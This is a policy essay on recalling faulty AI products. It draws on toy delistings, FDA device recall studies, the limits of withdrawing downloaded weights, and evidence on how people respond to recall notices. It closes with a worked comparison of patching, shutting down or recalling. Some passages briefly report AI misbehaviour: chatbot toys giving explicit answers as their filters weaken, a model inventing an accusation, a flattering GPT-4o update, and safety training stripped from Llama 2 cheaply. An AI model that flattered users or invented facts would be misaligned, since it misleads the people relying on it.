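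A year later PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the products PIRG had flagged. Amazon later removed AI toys from at least eight brands and now requires sellers to get approval before listing such toys. A campaign group found a few still on sale, according to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*.

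Delisting toys just before Christmas keeps many children from getting one but doesn't help those who already have one. Whether customers should return those toys depends on whether anyone can make them safe. Cross points out that the big AI companies have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots, yet let other companies build toys on the same models. If she is right that no suitable model exists, a filter is only a stopgap and the proper remedy is a refund. A maker that disagrees should have to show that its filter still works late in a long conversation.

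Sending a toy back does not delete any data it has collected. Teresa Murray of PIRG warns in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that such toys may collect children's voices, names and dates of birth. The company may store this data on its own computers, so the remedy has to include deleting it.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide the largest public record of recalls involving AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of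 all the events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for comparable devices in general. At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures, but other researchers working from the FDA's list have found similar rates.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. If a device with reported validation had a 3% chance of recall, one without it would have about an 8% chance. The FDA clears nearly all AI devices through a procedure that doesn't require new tests on patients, so a fault that shows up only in practice can easily reach the market.

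A later study makes the link between clinical testing and fewer recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank once the researchers allowed for other differences between devices. The risk of recall at any given time was then 1.39 times as high where information about a study was missing as where a study existed. The 95% range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Clinical testing is still worth requiring because it can reveal faults before they reach patients, but these figures alone don't prove that it prevents recalls.

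Hardware made a clearer difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. Equipment adds parts that can break, but some of the gap may come from how companies label fixes. A company that sells only software can correct a fault in an ordinary update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count such updates.

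None of these studies separates corrections, which leave the device in place, from removals, so the causes of recalls are only a rough guide to which faults a remote fix could reach. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) attributed 85 of 113 recalls, or 75%, to software. One device had 27 recalls, for faults that included a software error in estimating dose. Other recalls on their list involved problems that no download could fix, such as a probe handle that may crack and lubricating grease that leaves marks on head scans.

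Chen, Teng and colleagues found a lower share in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Using the root causes in FDA records, they attributed 75 of 162 recalls (46%) to software, against 9% for comparable devices without AI. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37, and if all of those were software faults, the share would rise to 69%. Software therefore probably accounts for between half and three-quarters of these recalls. Ren and colleagues write that few devices were formally withdrawn from the market, which fits with most recalls being corrections, but they don't count withdrawals separately.

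Even a software fix may require physical access to the device. Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, examined 523 recalls for software faults between 2002 and 2010. Only 13 mentioned that an upgrade would be available online. In most of the highest-risk recalls, the manufacturer's staff upgraded the software on site or the customer shipped the device back. Remote updates have become far more common since then, but a manufacturer should check that its devices can receive them before relying on them as the remedy.

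### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model with four billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up eight gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. It runs without any connection to its developer. People who download a model often train it further, merge it with another model, or round its weights so that it runs on a smaller computer. Each change produces a new file, often under a new name. A website can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the code.

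Google's removal of Gemma, a family of models whose weights it publishes, in November 2025 shows how little a developer can take back. At the end of October, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that a Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, with links to news stories that did not exist. Within days, Google took Gemma off AI Studio, a website where people could try it in a browser. Google said it had never meant Gemma as a consumer product for answering factual questions, and kept it available to developers through a programming interface.

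This step restricted one way of reaching the model, but the weights stayed available for download. Withdrawing them too would have had little effect on existing copies. In May 2025, Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind had announced that Gemma had passed 150 million downloads and that people had published more than 70,000 variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Google's step was a sensible way to keep casual users from treating Gemma as a reliable source of facts, but it did not make any copy of the model less likely to invent an accusation.

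Developers who withdraw a model's weights soon find copies elsewhere. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 and took it down almost at once, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Users who had already saved the files put them back online. In August 2024 the video-tool company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and volunteers uploaded a copy to the same site.

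Withdrawn datasets have persisted for even longer. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. In 2019, the owners had withdrawn two of these collections, MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's set of about ten million photographs of faces) and DukeMTMC (video of people on a university campus). Researchers kept using both, through copies and through new datasets that included the same images. Some may not have known about the withdrawal. Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't correct the weights of models already trained on it.

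The developer can't calculate what share of the copies in use a fix has reached, because download counts don't show how many copies are in use. One company may download a file once and run it on a thousand computers, while an automated test may download the same file every night and never put it to use.

### What a developer can still do

| Step | What it can achieve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
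| Delist the model | Stops new downloads from the official page | Existing copies and re-uploads |
| Notify known downloaders | Warns people who registered and may want a fix | Anonymous users and those who got the file from someone else |
| Publish a corrected release | Gives willing users a repair | The old version, and variants whose makers don't update them |
| Enforce licence terms | Puts legal pressure on companies the developer can identify | Anonymous users, and anyone whose licence permits continued use |
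| Ask hosting sites to act | Removes public copies and stops services that run the model for others | Private copies and file-sharing networks |

Notices work only if the developer knows whom to send them to. Hugging Face lets a developer require users to share a name and email address before downloading. Developers of powerful models should require this, since it is only a small inconvenience for users.

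If a developer replaces a model file on Hugging Face with a corrected one under the same name, the correction also reaches the many programs that load the model by name and fetch the newest file when they start. The owners of those programs may not expect the change, and the developer should announce it for the same reasons that apply to a hosted model. After Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in the image dataset LAION-5B in December 2023, LAION, the German non-profit that released it, took it offline. The following August, LAION published a version with more than 2,000 of the links removed, but this did not change the copies people had already saved.

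The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version and reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, although the developer has no technical means of doing so. The Apache licence, which many developers choose, grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. A stricter licence gives a company's lawyers a reason to install the correction, but it won't worry someone who runs the model anonymously at home.

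These steps can correct a large share of use even if they reach few copies, because use is very uneven. Suppose the developer of the dose chatbot had published its weights, and 10,000 people and companies had downloaded them. Twenty of those companies run services that receive 900,000 of the million questions asked each day, split equally among them. If 15 of the 20 install a corrected version, the correction covers 675,000 questions a day, or 67.5% of use, although only 0.15% of downloaders have acted. The developer should therefore phone the 20 companies before writing to anyone else.

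A recall notice works when the harm is accidental, because a company that uses the model to answer medical questions doesn't want to hurt its customers. But if the defect is that the model will help someone write damaging software, the notice fails, because the people most likely to misuse the model deliberately will ignore it and keep the old file.

### The dispute over publishing weights

Critics of open release object that it is irreversible. A developer that hosts its model can shut off a dangerous ability the same day it discovers it, even a year after release. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, and it also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a safety organisation, removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

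Supporters of downloadable weights answer that anyone who can recall a model can also take it away or change it against its users' wishes. Replika's users lost a companion they knew, and Fable's users lost access because of an unpublished government order. Someone with a private copy of the weights is safe from both. A hospital with its own copy, for example, can test one version thoroughly and keep it for years.

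Open weights also allow repairs that the developer can't or won't make. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided or slanted answers on subjects that China's government censors. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version that it had trained to answer questions on those subjects. Users of a hosted model could not have done this. Outside researchers can also examine the weights, and may find a defect that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. But a repaired version, like any corrected release, helps only those who install it.

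Whether a developer should release weights it cannot recall depends largely on the worst thing the model could plausibly do. For a small model that sometimes invents facts, users' freedom to inspect and keep it matters more than a recall power the developer would rarely use. But if a model might be able to help someone cause mass casualties, a repair that reaches most users is not enough, and the developer should withhold the weights until it has strong evidence that the model lacks that ability.

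Many models fall between these extremes, and their developers could offer them as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. A high share of AI device recalls occur in the first year after clearance, which suggests that a year of hosted use would reveal many defects while the developer could still correct every copy. The delay would hold up outside researchers, but giving them the weights early is risky. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. It is safer to let researchers study the weights on the developer's own computers, where they can run experiments but can't copy the weights.

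## Telling people, and how many respond

A developer that publishes corrected weights has to persuade other people to install them. Carmakers have long had the same problem, because a dealer can repair a car only if its owner brings it in. The provider of a hosted chatbot can patch it even for users who haven't heard of the defect, but the patch doesn't help a parent who has already written down a wrong dose. That parent needs a message, and research on recall notices gives some idea of how many people would act on one.

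### How many owners respond

NHTSA's January 2025 study covers 3,297 recalls of cars and other light vehicles from 2010 to 2022. It uses each recall's completion rate at the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available, so that recalls with longer records don't look better. By then the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles. The rate was lowest for recalls that began in 2015 (52%) and highest for those that began in 2022 (69%).

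The 61% counts every vehicle equally, so it mostly reflects the largest recalls. Most recalls did better. Of the 3,297 recalls, 2,515 included no vehicle more than four years old, and 1,963 of those got at least 75% of their vehicles repaired. So at least 60% of all the recalls reached that level.

Completion rates were roughly 80% when owners learned within 60 days of the maker's report to NHTSA that a remedy was available, and roughly 50% when they had to wait a year. An owner who phones a dealer and learns that there are no parts may never phone again. But some of the difference has other causes. The Takata airbag recalls, for example, involved both a shortage of parts and cars up to 20 years old. NHTSA's statistical model uses delay, the age of the oldest vehicle and the manufacturer, and predicts the completion rate to within ten percentage points for only 61% of recalls. Much of the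 remaining variation may depend on factors NHTSA has no data on, such as owners' incomes.

Following one model year over time shows the effect of age most clearly. The study prints two versions of its model-year table, which differ by several points but show the same trend. When the oldest vehicles in a recall were 2015 models, makers remedied 71% or 75% of the vehicles in 2018 recalls, depending on the version, and 38% or 42% in 2022 recalls.

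Owners of new cars return to the dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer has their details, but older cars change hands. In its 2026 study of outreach, NHTSA reports that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls get a new owner or a new address every year. At 30% a year, spread evenly across vehicles, a list of owners would be right for only 34% of them after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). One manufacturer used certified post and found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its letters. A car's age therefore partly reflects how well the maker knows who owns it. Similarly, an AI developer can probably reach a chatbot user with an account more easily than someone running a copied weights file.

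Many people who receive the message still don't act. *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office report, draws on earlier research and interviews with 27 organisations. It lists five main influences on whether owners respond: convenience, how dangerous the defect seems, whether they know about it, whether parts are available, and the vehicle's age. Even a free repair takes time, and in a 2018 survey that NHTSA cites, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for ignoring a recall.

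In *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), CPSC staff explain the losses with a model from communication research in which a person passes through 12 steps, from seeing a message to acting on it and keeping up the new behaviour. If 90% of people got through each step, only 28% would complete all 12 (0.9^12). A notice can therefore fail badly even when no single step loses many people.

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) asked 1,147 people what they had done about a recalled product they owned. Half had contacted the company, 13% had thrown the product away, 24% had kept using it with extra caution, and 13% had done nothing. Answers varied widely by country, with 70% of Irish respondents contacting the company but only 34% of Bulgarians. A company that counts returns would record the people who threw the product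 away as not responding, even though they were safe from it.

### What a direct notice adds

The most quoted figures on recall notices come from 865 household-goods cases that the CPSC closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Carol Cave, a deputy director at the agency, presented them at a workshop in July 2017. Consumers had corrected about 6% of the products when the company relied on a press release, and about 50% when it contacted nearly all buyers directly (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018*, 2018). Williams (2018) concluded in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* that direct notice was the most effective kind, though he says the cases start in 2014.

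He is probably right, but the notice can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups of products differ. A company may skip the press release only if it can show that it can reach all or nearly all of its buyers. Few sellers of toasters can do that. Walt Sanders, a consultant at the workshop, had done so for a maker of bicycle frames, which cost $8,000 each and had 425 buyers. Two other recalls involved personal emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help after a fall. Each recall covered about 200,000 devices, the firms knew who had them, and the correction rates were very high. Someone who depends on such a device has a strong reason to replace it, however they hear about the recall.

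Suppose a press release alone would have led owners to correct 25% of products like these. Direct notice would then account for 25 percentage points of the gap, and differences in the products and their owners would account for the other 19. The 25% is invented, but response does vary greatly between products, as these older figures show.

| Products | Country and period | Share returned or corrected | Reported by |
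|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | United States, 2013–16 | 4% | CPSC |
| $10,000 or more | United States, 2013–16 | 32% | CPSC |
| Cribs and strollers, average price $188 | United States, 2010–11 | 15% | CPSC |
| Under £10 | Britain, study of 2000 | Usually under 10% | CPSC |
| Over £10 | Britain, study of 2000 | 44–51% | CPSC |
| Clothing | Australia, 1987–2010 | 18% | European Commission |
| Motor vehicles | Australia, 1987–2010 | 80% | European Commission |

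These rates are not strictly comparable. For cribs and strollers, the rate rises from 15% to 20% once CPSC staff leave out products that families had probably stopped using. The workshop figures, by contrast, can overstate the response, because when a repair comes as a kit, the agency knows how many people asked for the kit but not how many fitted it. Nancy Cowles of the campaign group Kids In Danger also pointed out that the CPSC had counted only closed cases, and that a recall with a poor response is likely to stay open.

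A change in the rules for child car seats gives a fairer estimate of the effect of direct contact, because we can compare the same kind of product before and after. From 1993, American manufacturers had to include a postage-paid registration card with every new seat. Registration rose from 3% to an average of 27%, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. If the extra repairs all came from the extra 24% of owners who registered, registering raised an owner's chance of getting the repair by about 32 percentage points (7.7 ÷ 24). This figure is rough because other things changed in those years too. The effect is large, but smaller than the 44 points in the CPSC's comparison.

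The best evidence comes from an experiment with 10,013 people in ten EU countries, which the European Commission published in 2021. While participants answered questions about products they were supposed to own, some saw an email about a recall and others saw a general banner advertisement. A quarter of those who saw the email clicked on it, compared with 17% for the banner. Those who clicked then read a full notice. When the notice addressed them personally, 72% decided to act on it, compared with 31% when it was generic.

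The second pair of figures exaggerates the effect a little, since only people who had clicked saw the full notice, and the two groups of clickers may differ. It is safer to count everyone: if each person saw the same type of message throughout, 18% of the email group (0.25 × 0.72) and 5% of the banner group (0.17 × 0.31) went ahead with the recall. Nobody had a real product to return, so neither percentage predicts the response to a real recall. But the messages were assigned at random, so the difference is due to the message. The difference could be larger in a real recall, because everyone in the banner group had the banner on their screen, while most owners never see a press release.

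General publicity still has some use. In the 32 crib and stroller recalls, 15 firms reported sending no direct notices but received more than 450,000 inquiries. Publicity is also the only way to reach people whose contact details the company doesn't have.

### What raised the Takata repair rate

The Takata airbag recall became the largest test of outreach in the history of car recalls. The airbag's inflator could explode and spray metal into the car. By January 2024, these explosions had killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to GAO. Early repair rates were often low. Mercedes-Benz had repaired 12% of its Takata vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall, compared with 70% in its other recalls. By the time of GAO's report, manufacturers had repaired almost 80% of the vehicles overall, even though the cars were old.

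NHTSA made the companies do far more than post a letter, and an independent monitor reported on their efforts. They contacted owners at least once a month by post, email, phone and social media, and offered towing and loan cars. Fourteen manufacturers tried door-to-door visits, and eleven sent technicians to repair cars at owners' homes, according to NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*. The repair rate rose most sharply for 2006 Ford Rangers, from 6% in January 2018 to 82% by October, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates*. Ford had urged some of the owners not to drive until their cars were repaired. Across the industry, manufacturers completed another 7.5 million repairs in 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020).

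The sender affected how many owners responded. Many owners distrusted letters that looked like mass mailings and suspected a sales pitch. In 2019, state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own logo to about 4.6 million owners, and according to NHTSA, repair rates were two to three times those from manufacturers' notices alone. One carmaker wrote jointly with an insurance company and got a completion rate 350% higher than usual. In Virginia, the E-ZPass road-toll organisation emailed about 37,000 account holders, and their completion rate was eight to ten times that of other methods.

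Such multiples can sound more impressive than they are. These campaigns largely targeted people who had ignored earlier letters, so the usual response was probably low. If 2% of them respond to an ordinary letter, a rate 350% higher is 9%. NHTSA also describes pilots and comparisons, but there is no sign that anyone randomly assigned owners to different messages. Emails from a toll company, for example, may have done well because the company has recent addresses and its emails reached people. GAO recommended that NHTSA regularly study why repair rates are low and keep a proper record of what such partnerships achieve, and NHTSA agreed.

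An AI provider could do better research at almost no cost. Before notifying a million users, it could send two versions of the notice to a few thousand of them chosen at random, see within hours which version led more people to act, and send that one to everyone else. Everyone would still be warned, since only the wording would differ.

Even a good message doesn't persuade everyone. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and NHTSA credits this ban for the country's 99.9% completion rate. The provider of a hosted model can similarly force deployers to stop using an old version by switching it off, but it can't control what people do with answers they have already received.

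### Words that weaken a warning

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires recall notices for consumer goods to carry the headline "Product safety recall". The notice must describe the hazard clearly and avoid anything that could make it seem smaller, such as the expressions "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary" and "in rare situations". It also may not say that the company has received no reports of accidents.

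Before the regulation was written, the European Commission's researchers held focus groups in Bulgaria, Germany, Ireland and Portugal, where participants read several versions of a notice about a coffee machine. They found "voluntary product recall" weak or confusing, and some couldn't tell who was acting voluntarily. "Does that mean they're doing that voluntarily?" one Irish participant asked. Several people were willing to keep using the machine for a while after reading that it could overheat, and one said they would probably make another coffee or two first. A warning of an electric shock made people want to stop at once.

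The Takata monitor's interviews also suggest this. Many owners had read that their airbag was defective and concluded that it might fail to inflate. Some thought they would be safe if they wore a seat belt. The monitor found that words such as "kill" and "explode" did more to make owners act than "defective" or "faulty".

The focus group is weaker evidence than the experiment on direct contact, because participants only described what they would do. The Commission's experiment also varied the content and layout of the notice, but the researchers used only the effect of direct contact to estimate how much money better recalls could save. A company that has to choose should therefore work on finding the right people before improving the text.

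A fair objection to the rule is that it forbids some true statements. Nearly all CPSC recalls are voluntary, in the sense that the company agreed to them. But notices lose little by omitting "voluntary", because it describes the company's dealings with the regulator and doesn't help the owner judge the danger. Banning "in rare situations" is harder to defend, because people could use a frequency to decide how urgently to act. They may also stop reading notices if every one sounds like an emergency. Several people at the CPSC's workshop wanted the agency to grade hazards so that the worst would stand out.

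Saying that an AI system's harmful answers are rare would be poor guidance, because nearly every behavioural defect is rare when counted per answer.

 

A notice that says so gives almost everyone a reason to ignore it. A description of which answers went wrong is more useful, because readers can use it to check their own.

### Who still needs telling after a patch

A patch to a hosted model changes future answers but doesn't reach people who have already acted on earlier ones, and they may not be users themselves. For example, a father might ask about a dose and tell the childminder, who then gives that dose to the child. A doctor's letter or a school's first-aid sheet may repeat the answer for months.

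There is a precedent in medicine. In 2016 Britain's medicines regulator announced that a calculator in software used by many family doctors had been getting some patients' risk of heart disease wrong. Correcting the software could not help patients who had already started a drug they didn't need or gone without one they did, so the regulator told doctors to contact patients who needed different treatment. Doctors could do this because medical records showed whose risk the software had calculated.

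Deployers also need a notice so that they can find out whether the defect reached their own customers and then retest their product, because even a good patch can cause problems in it. Suppose a defective model treats a child's weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms, so that every dose comes out 2.2 times too large. One deployer notices the pattern and has its software divide such doses by 2.2. If the provider then fixes the model without telling deployers, that deployer's customers will start getting less than half the dose they need.

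AI companies have so far told individual users more about leaked data than about bad answers. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI published an explanation and contacted the affected subscribers. OpenAI also published two detailed accounts of what went wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but neither gave users a way to find out which of their conversations were affected, or advised them to reconsider decisions they had made with the model's encouragement.

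Anthropic handled a technical fault in much the same way. In September 2025 it described three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The account was unusually frank and would help an engineer understand the failure, but a programmer could not use it to work out which code to check again.

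The law probably explains much of the difference. Every US state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data leaks, but no general US rule requires an AI company to tell someone that its system gave them dangerous advice. Companies also have reasons to stay quiet, since a notice admitting that the system gave a wrong dose could help the recipient sue. But staying quiet is also legally risky, because courts in many states can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale.

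### A notice for three weeks of wrong doses

Suppose the dose chatbot had the fault with pounds and kilograms from 3 to 23 March. At the earlier rate of 100 dangerous answers a day, roughly 2,100 of its 21 million answers about medicines were dangerous. If the company warned everyone who had asked about a medicine, only one warning in 10,000 would concern a dangerous answer. To warn fewer people, the company can search its stored conversations for children's doses and weights in pounds. If the search finds 40,000 conversations, including all the dangerous ones, about one in 19 of them is dangerous. A second program can then recalculate each dose and pick out the wrong ones, and pharmacists can check a sample.

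A person whose answer was wrong might receive this:

> **Safety warning: we gave you a dangerous dose for a child.** On 19 March you asked our chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a child who weighs 22 pounds. It answered 330 mg, but the most a child of that weight should have at one time is 150 mg. Too much paracetamol can destroy a child's liver and can kill. If a child has had this dose in the past few days, call your poison helpline or emergency number now, even if the child seems well. Signs of liver damage can take a day or more to appear. Do not use the answer again. If you wrote the dose down, throw the note away, and tell anyone else who looks after the child. We corrected the fault on 23 March, but the wrong answer is still in your chat history. To speak to a pharmacist for free at any hour, call the number in the app.

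The date, the weight and the quoted answer let readers see at once that the warning is about them, as a photograph does in a recall notice for a coffee machine. The notice names the injury and leaves out how rarely the fault occurred. It directs readers to the app for the phone number because fraudsters could easily copy a message about a sick child, and many owners mistook genuine Takata letters for scams. The company should send the notice in the language of the original conversation. One carmaker's Takata repairs increased after it added Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese to its postcards.

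The company should send the notice before the patch is ready, because the parent can act on it immediately. A carmaker that writes too early may frustrate owners, who can do nothing until the parts arrive. Treatment for a paracetamol overdose works best within about eight hours, so the company should first contact the people who asked most recently, ideally by phone if it has their numbers.

One message won't be enough. If people responded at the 50% rate of the CPSC's direct-notice recalls, about 1,050 of the 2,100 dangerous answers would remain uncorrected in people's memories or notes. Some new cars display a recall message on the dashboard when the driver starts the car, and show it again every seven days until the driver dismisses it. A chatbot can show its warning above the user's next conversation and ask them to confirm they've read it, and the company can email people who have stopped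 using the app. For a danger this urgent, the chatbot should repeat the message daily, and staff should phone anyone who hasn't responded.

| Who needs to know | How to reach them | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| People who received a wrong dose | App, email, text message and phone | The notice above |
| Others who asked about a child's dose in those weeks | App and email | The fault, the dates and how to check their answer |
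| People without an account, or whose history is gone | Start screen, news media, pharmacies and children's clinics | A public warning with the same instructions |
| Deployers | Their named safety contact, by phone and email | A technical notice |

Searching conversations about children's health raises privacy concerns. A narrow automated search for one kind of error is easier to justify than letting staff browse conversations, and the company should tell users in advance that it may search for this purpose. It should not keep deleted conversations in case a defect turns up. Users who deleted theirs will have to rely on the public warning, so the company should take that warning seriously even when most notices go out directly.

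The technical notice to deployers should give the affected model versions, the exact times the fault began and ended, and a plain description of what triggers it. It should include test questions with the right and wrong answers, so that deployers can check their own products within the hour. It should also list what the patch changed and ask deployers to look for any corrections they made themselves that now do harm. If the provider has kept records of the requests, it can list the affected ones. Deployers who pay for a service in which the provider keeps no records will have to search their own.

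Most importantly, the provider has to specify in the notice who will tell the affected patients, parents or customers, because it usually doesn't know who they are. Under the FDA's recall rules, a company that receives a recall notice is supposed to follow its instructions and, where necessary, pass it on to its own customers. AI providers could write the same duty into their contracts, with a one-day deadline for dangers like this one, and require deployers to report how many people they contacted and how many replied.

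## Choosing between patch, shutdown and return

The share of owners who respond to a notice matters much more when they have to return a device than when the supplier can change or switch off the system without their help. A supplier may therefore have to choose between a fast patch of doubtful quality and a sound repair that half the owners will ignore.

| | Patch | Shutdown | Physical return |
|---|---|---|---|
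| Speed | About a day for a rollback, weeks for further training | Hours | About two months before most owners can act |
| Coverage | Nearly complete if the supplier runs the model or the device is online | Complete for copies the supplier runs | From 4% for the cheapest household goods to about 80% for cars with a prompt remedy |
| Efficacy | Uncertain until someone tests it | Complete for future use | Complete if the owner gets a sound replacement or a refund |
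| Harm done by the remedy | New faults in other answers | Loss of the service, which is worst for people with no substitute | Time without the device, or surgery if it is an implant |
| Reversibility | Good if the supplier kept the old version | Good in principle, though deployers may have left | Poor |
| Ease of checking | Installations are easy to count, but changes in behaviour are hard to test | Easy, since a request gets either an answer or an error | Returns are easy to count, but nobody counts the items owners throw away |

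A patch to an AI agent is harder to undo than a patch to a chatbot, because an agent may store memories and act on other systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends rehearsing a rollback, with saved copies of the agent's memory and records of the tool versions it used. A rollback won't reverse some effects, such as a payment the agent has already sent. The paper advises developers to identify such actions before switching on an update and to control them more strictly.

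The clearest evidence that a remedy can do more harm than the defect comes from heart implants. Bracke and van Gelder (2015), in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, reviewed what happened after warnings about leads, the wires that connect an implanted device to the heart. One model, the Accufix, contained a wire that could break, and the medical response to the warning caused more deaths than the broken wires did. In a Canadian study of 533 patients whose doctors replaced a recalled defibrillator unit, 5.8% had major complications and two died. The faulty units had caused fewer complications. Bracke and van Gelder suggest waiting, in many cases, until the patient needs a new unit anyway. Similarly, the fix for a minor AI defect can wait for a release that deployers would have to test anyway.

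Records of returns are often incomplete, even though returns should be easy to check. For CPSC recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020, GAO found that only 61% of firms had submitted more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports.

### Counting the incidents that remain

A simple calculation puts speed, coverage and efficacy on one scale. Let *m* be the number of harmful incidents a month, *T* the months until the remedy arrives, *L* the months for which people would go on using the product, *c* the coverage and *e* the efficacy. Then

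expected incidents = m[T + (1 − ce)(L − T)].

The defect causes *m* incidents a month until the remedy arrives. The remedy then prevents a share *ce* of them, and the rest continue. Harm caused by the remedy needs to be counted separately because it may affect different people.

The results below are illustrative, and the values *m* = 10 and *L* = 12 are invented, as are the efficacy figures. Patch coverage is close to the 99.3% NHTSA lists for Tesla's window recall, and the two response rates for returns are the CPSC's averages for direct notices and press releases. Two months is roughly how long a US carmaker has to write to owners.

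| Course | T | c | e | Incidents in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | – | 120 |
| Weak patch | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 52 |
| Strong patch | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Return, direct notice | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 70 |
| Return, press release | 2 | 0.06 | 1 | 114 |
| Shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1, plus the harm of losing the service |
| Restriction, then a checked patch | 0.1, then 2 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 12, plus the harm of the restriction |

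For the weak patch, for example, the sum is 10 × [0.5 + (1 − 0.594) × 11.5] = 51.7.

### What decides each result

The number of incidents a patch prevents depends mostly on its efficacy. Raising the weak patch's efficacy from 60% to 90% would prevent 34 more incidents, while releasing it a week earlier would prevent one or two, and reaching the last 1% of copies would prevent less than one. The gain in efficacy would even justify holding the patch back for another two weeks, since a strong patch after a full month leaves only 22 incidents.

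Carmakers' experience suggests that a software fix may not work the first time. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics*, from a trade data site, counts 232 software recalls in the United States in 2025 and puts the rework rate at 13.4%. That May, Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles over the software for their rear-view cameras. Volvo had to replace the fix with different software after dealers had already repaired 92.56% of the vehicles, and every repaired car needed a second visit, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. By September, Polestar, a related carmaker, was on its third camera fix for the same 27,816 cars.

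The response rate matters most for a return. If 80% of owners responded, the return would leave 40 incidents instead of 70. Even if every owner responded, it would leave 20, because that many happen in the two months before the return begins. In this example, the strong patch therefore leaves fewer incidents than any return could, and the weak patch leaves fewer than a return with a response rate below 68%.

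The figure of 70 is also too low, because owners don't all respond on the day the remedy arrives. If half of them responded at an even pace over the remaining ten months, there would be 95 incidents. For cars, 50% within about a year is a good result. CarPro's *Recalls hit 28 million vehicles in 2025* cites a count by the company Recall Masters, in which owners had by February 2026 brought in about 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025, and calls this unusually high. A supplier also can't assume that more people will respond when the danger is greater. In the CPSC's household-goods cases, products that staff had judged higher-risk had lower correction rates than the others.

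Over the year, a shutdown prevents 16 to 17 more incidents than the strong patch, but people go without the service for 11.9 months. A shutdown is the better choice only if a month without the service does less harm than about 1.4 incidents. If the supplier has only the weak patch, the threshold rises to about 4.3 incidents. Few widely used services are worth so little, although a toy or a novelty app might be.

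### Restrict first, restore with a checked patch

A supplier can combine the speed of a shutdown with the lower cost of a patch. It restricts the faulty function after 0.1 months (three days), develops and tests a patch, and restores the function at the end of the second month. If the restriction stops all the harm while it lasts, the total is

10 × [0.1 + (1 − 0.891) × 10] = 11.9 incidents.

If the restriction stops only 90% of the harm, the total is about 14.

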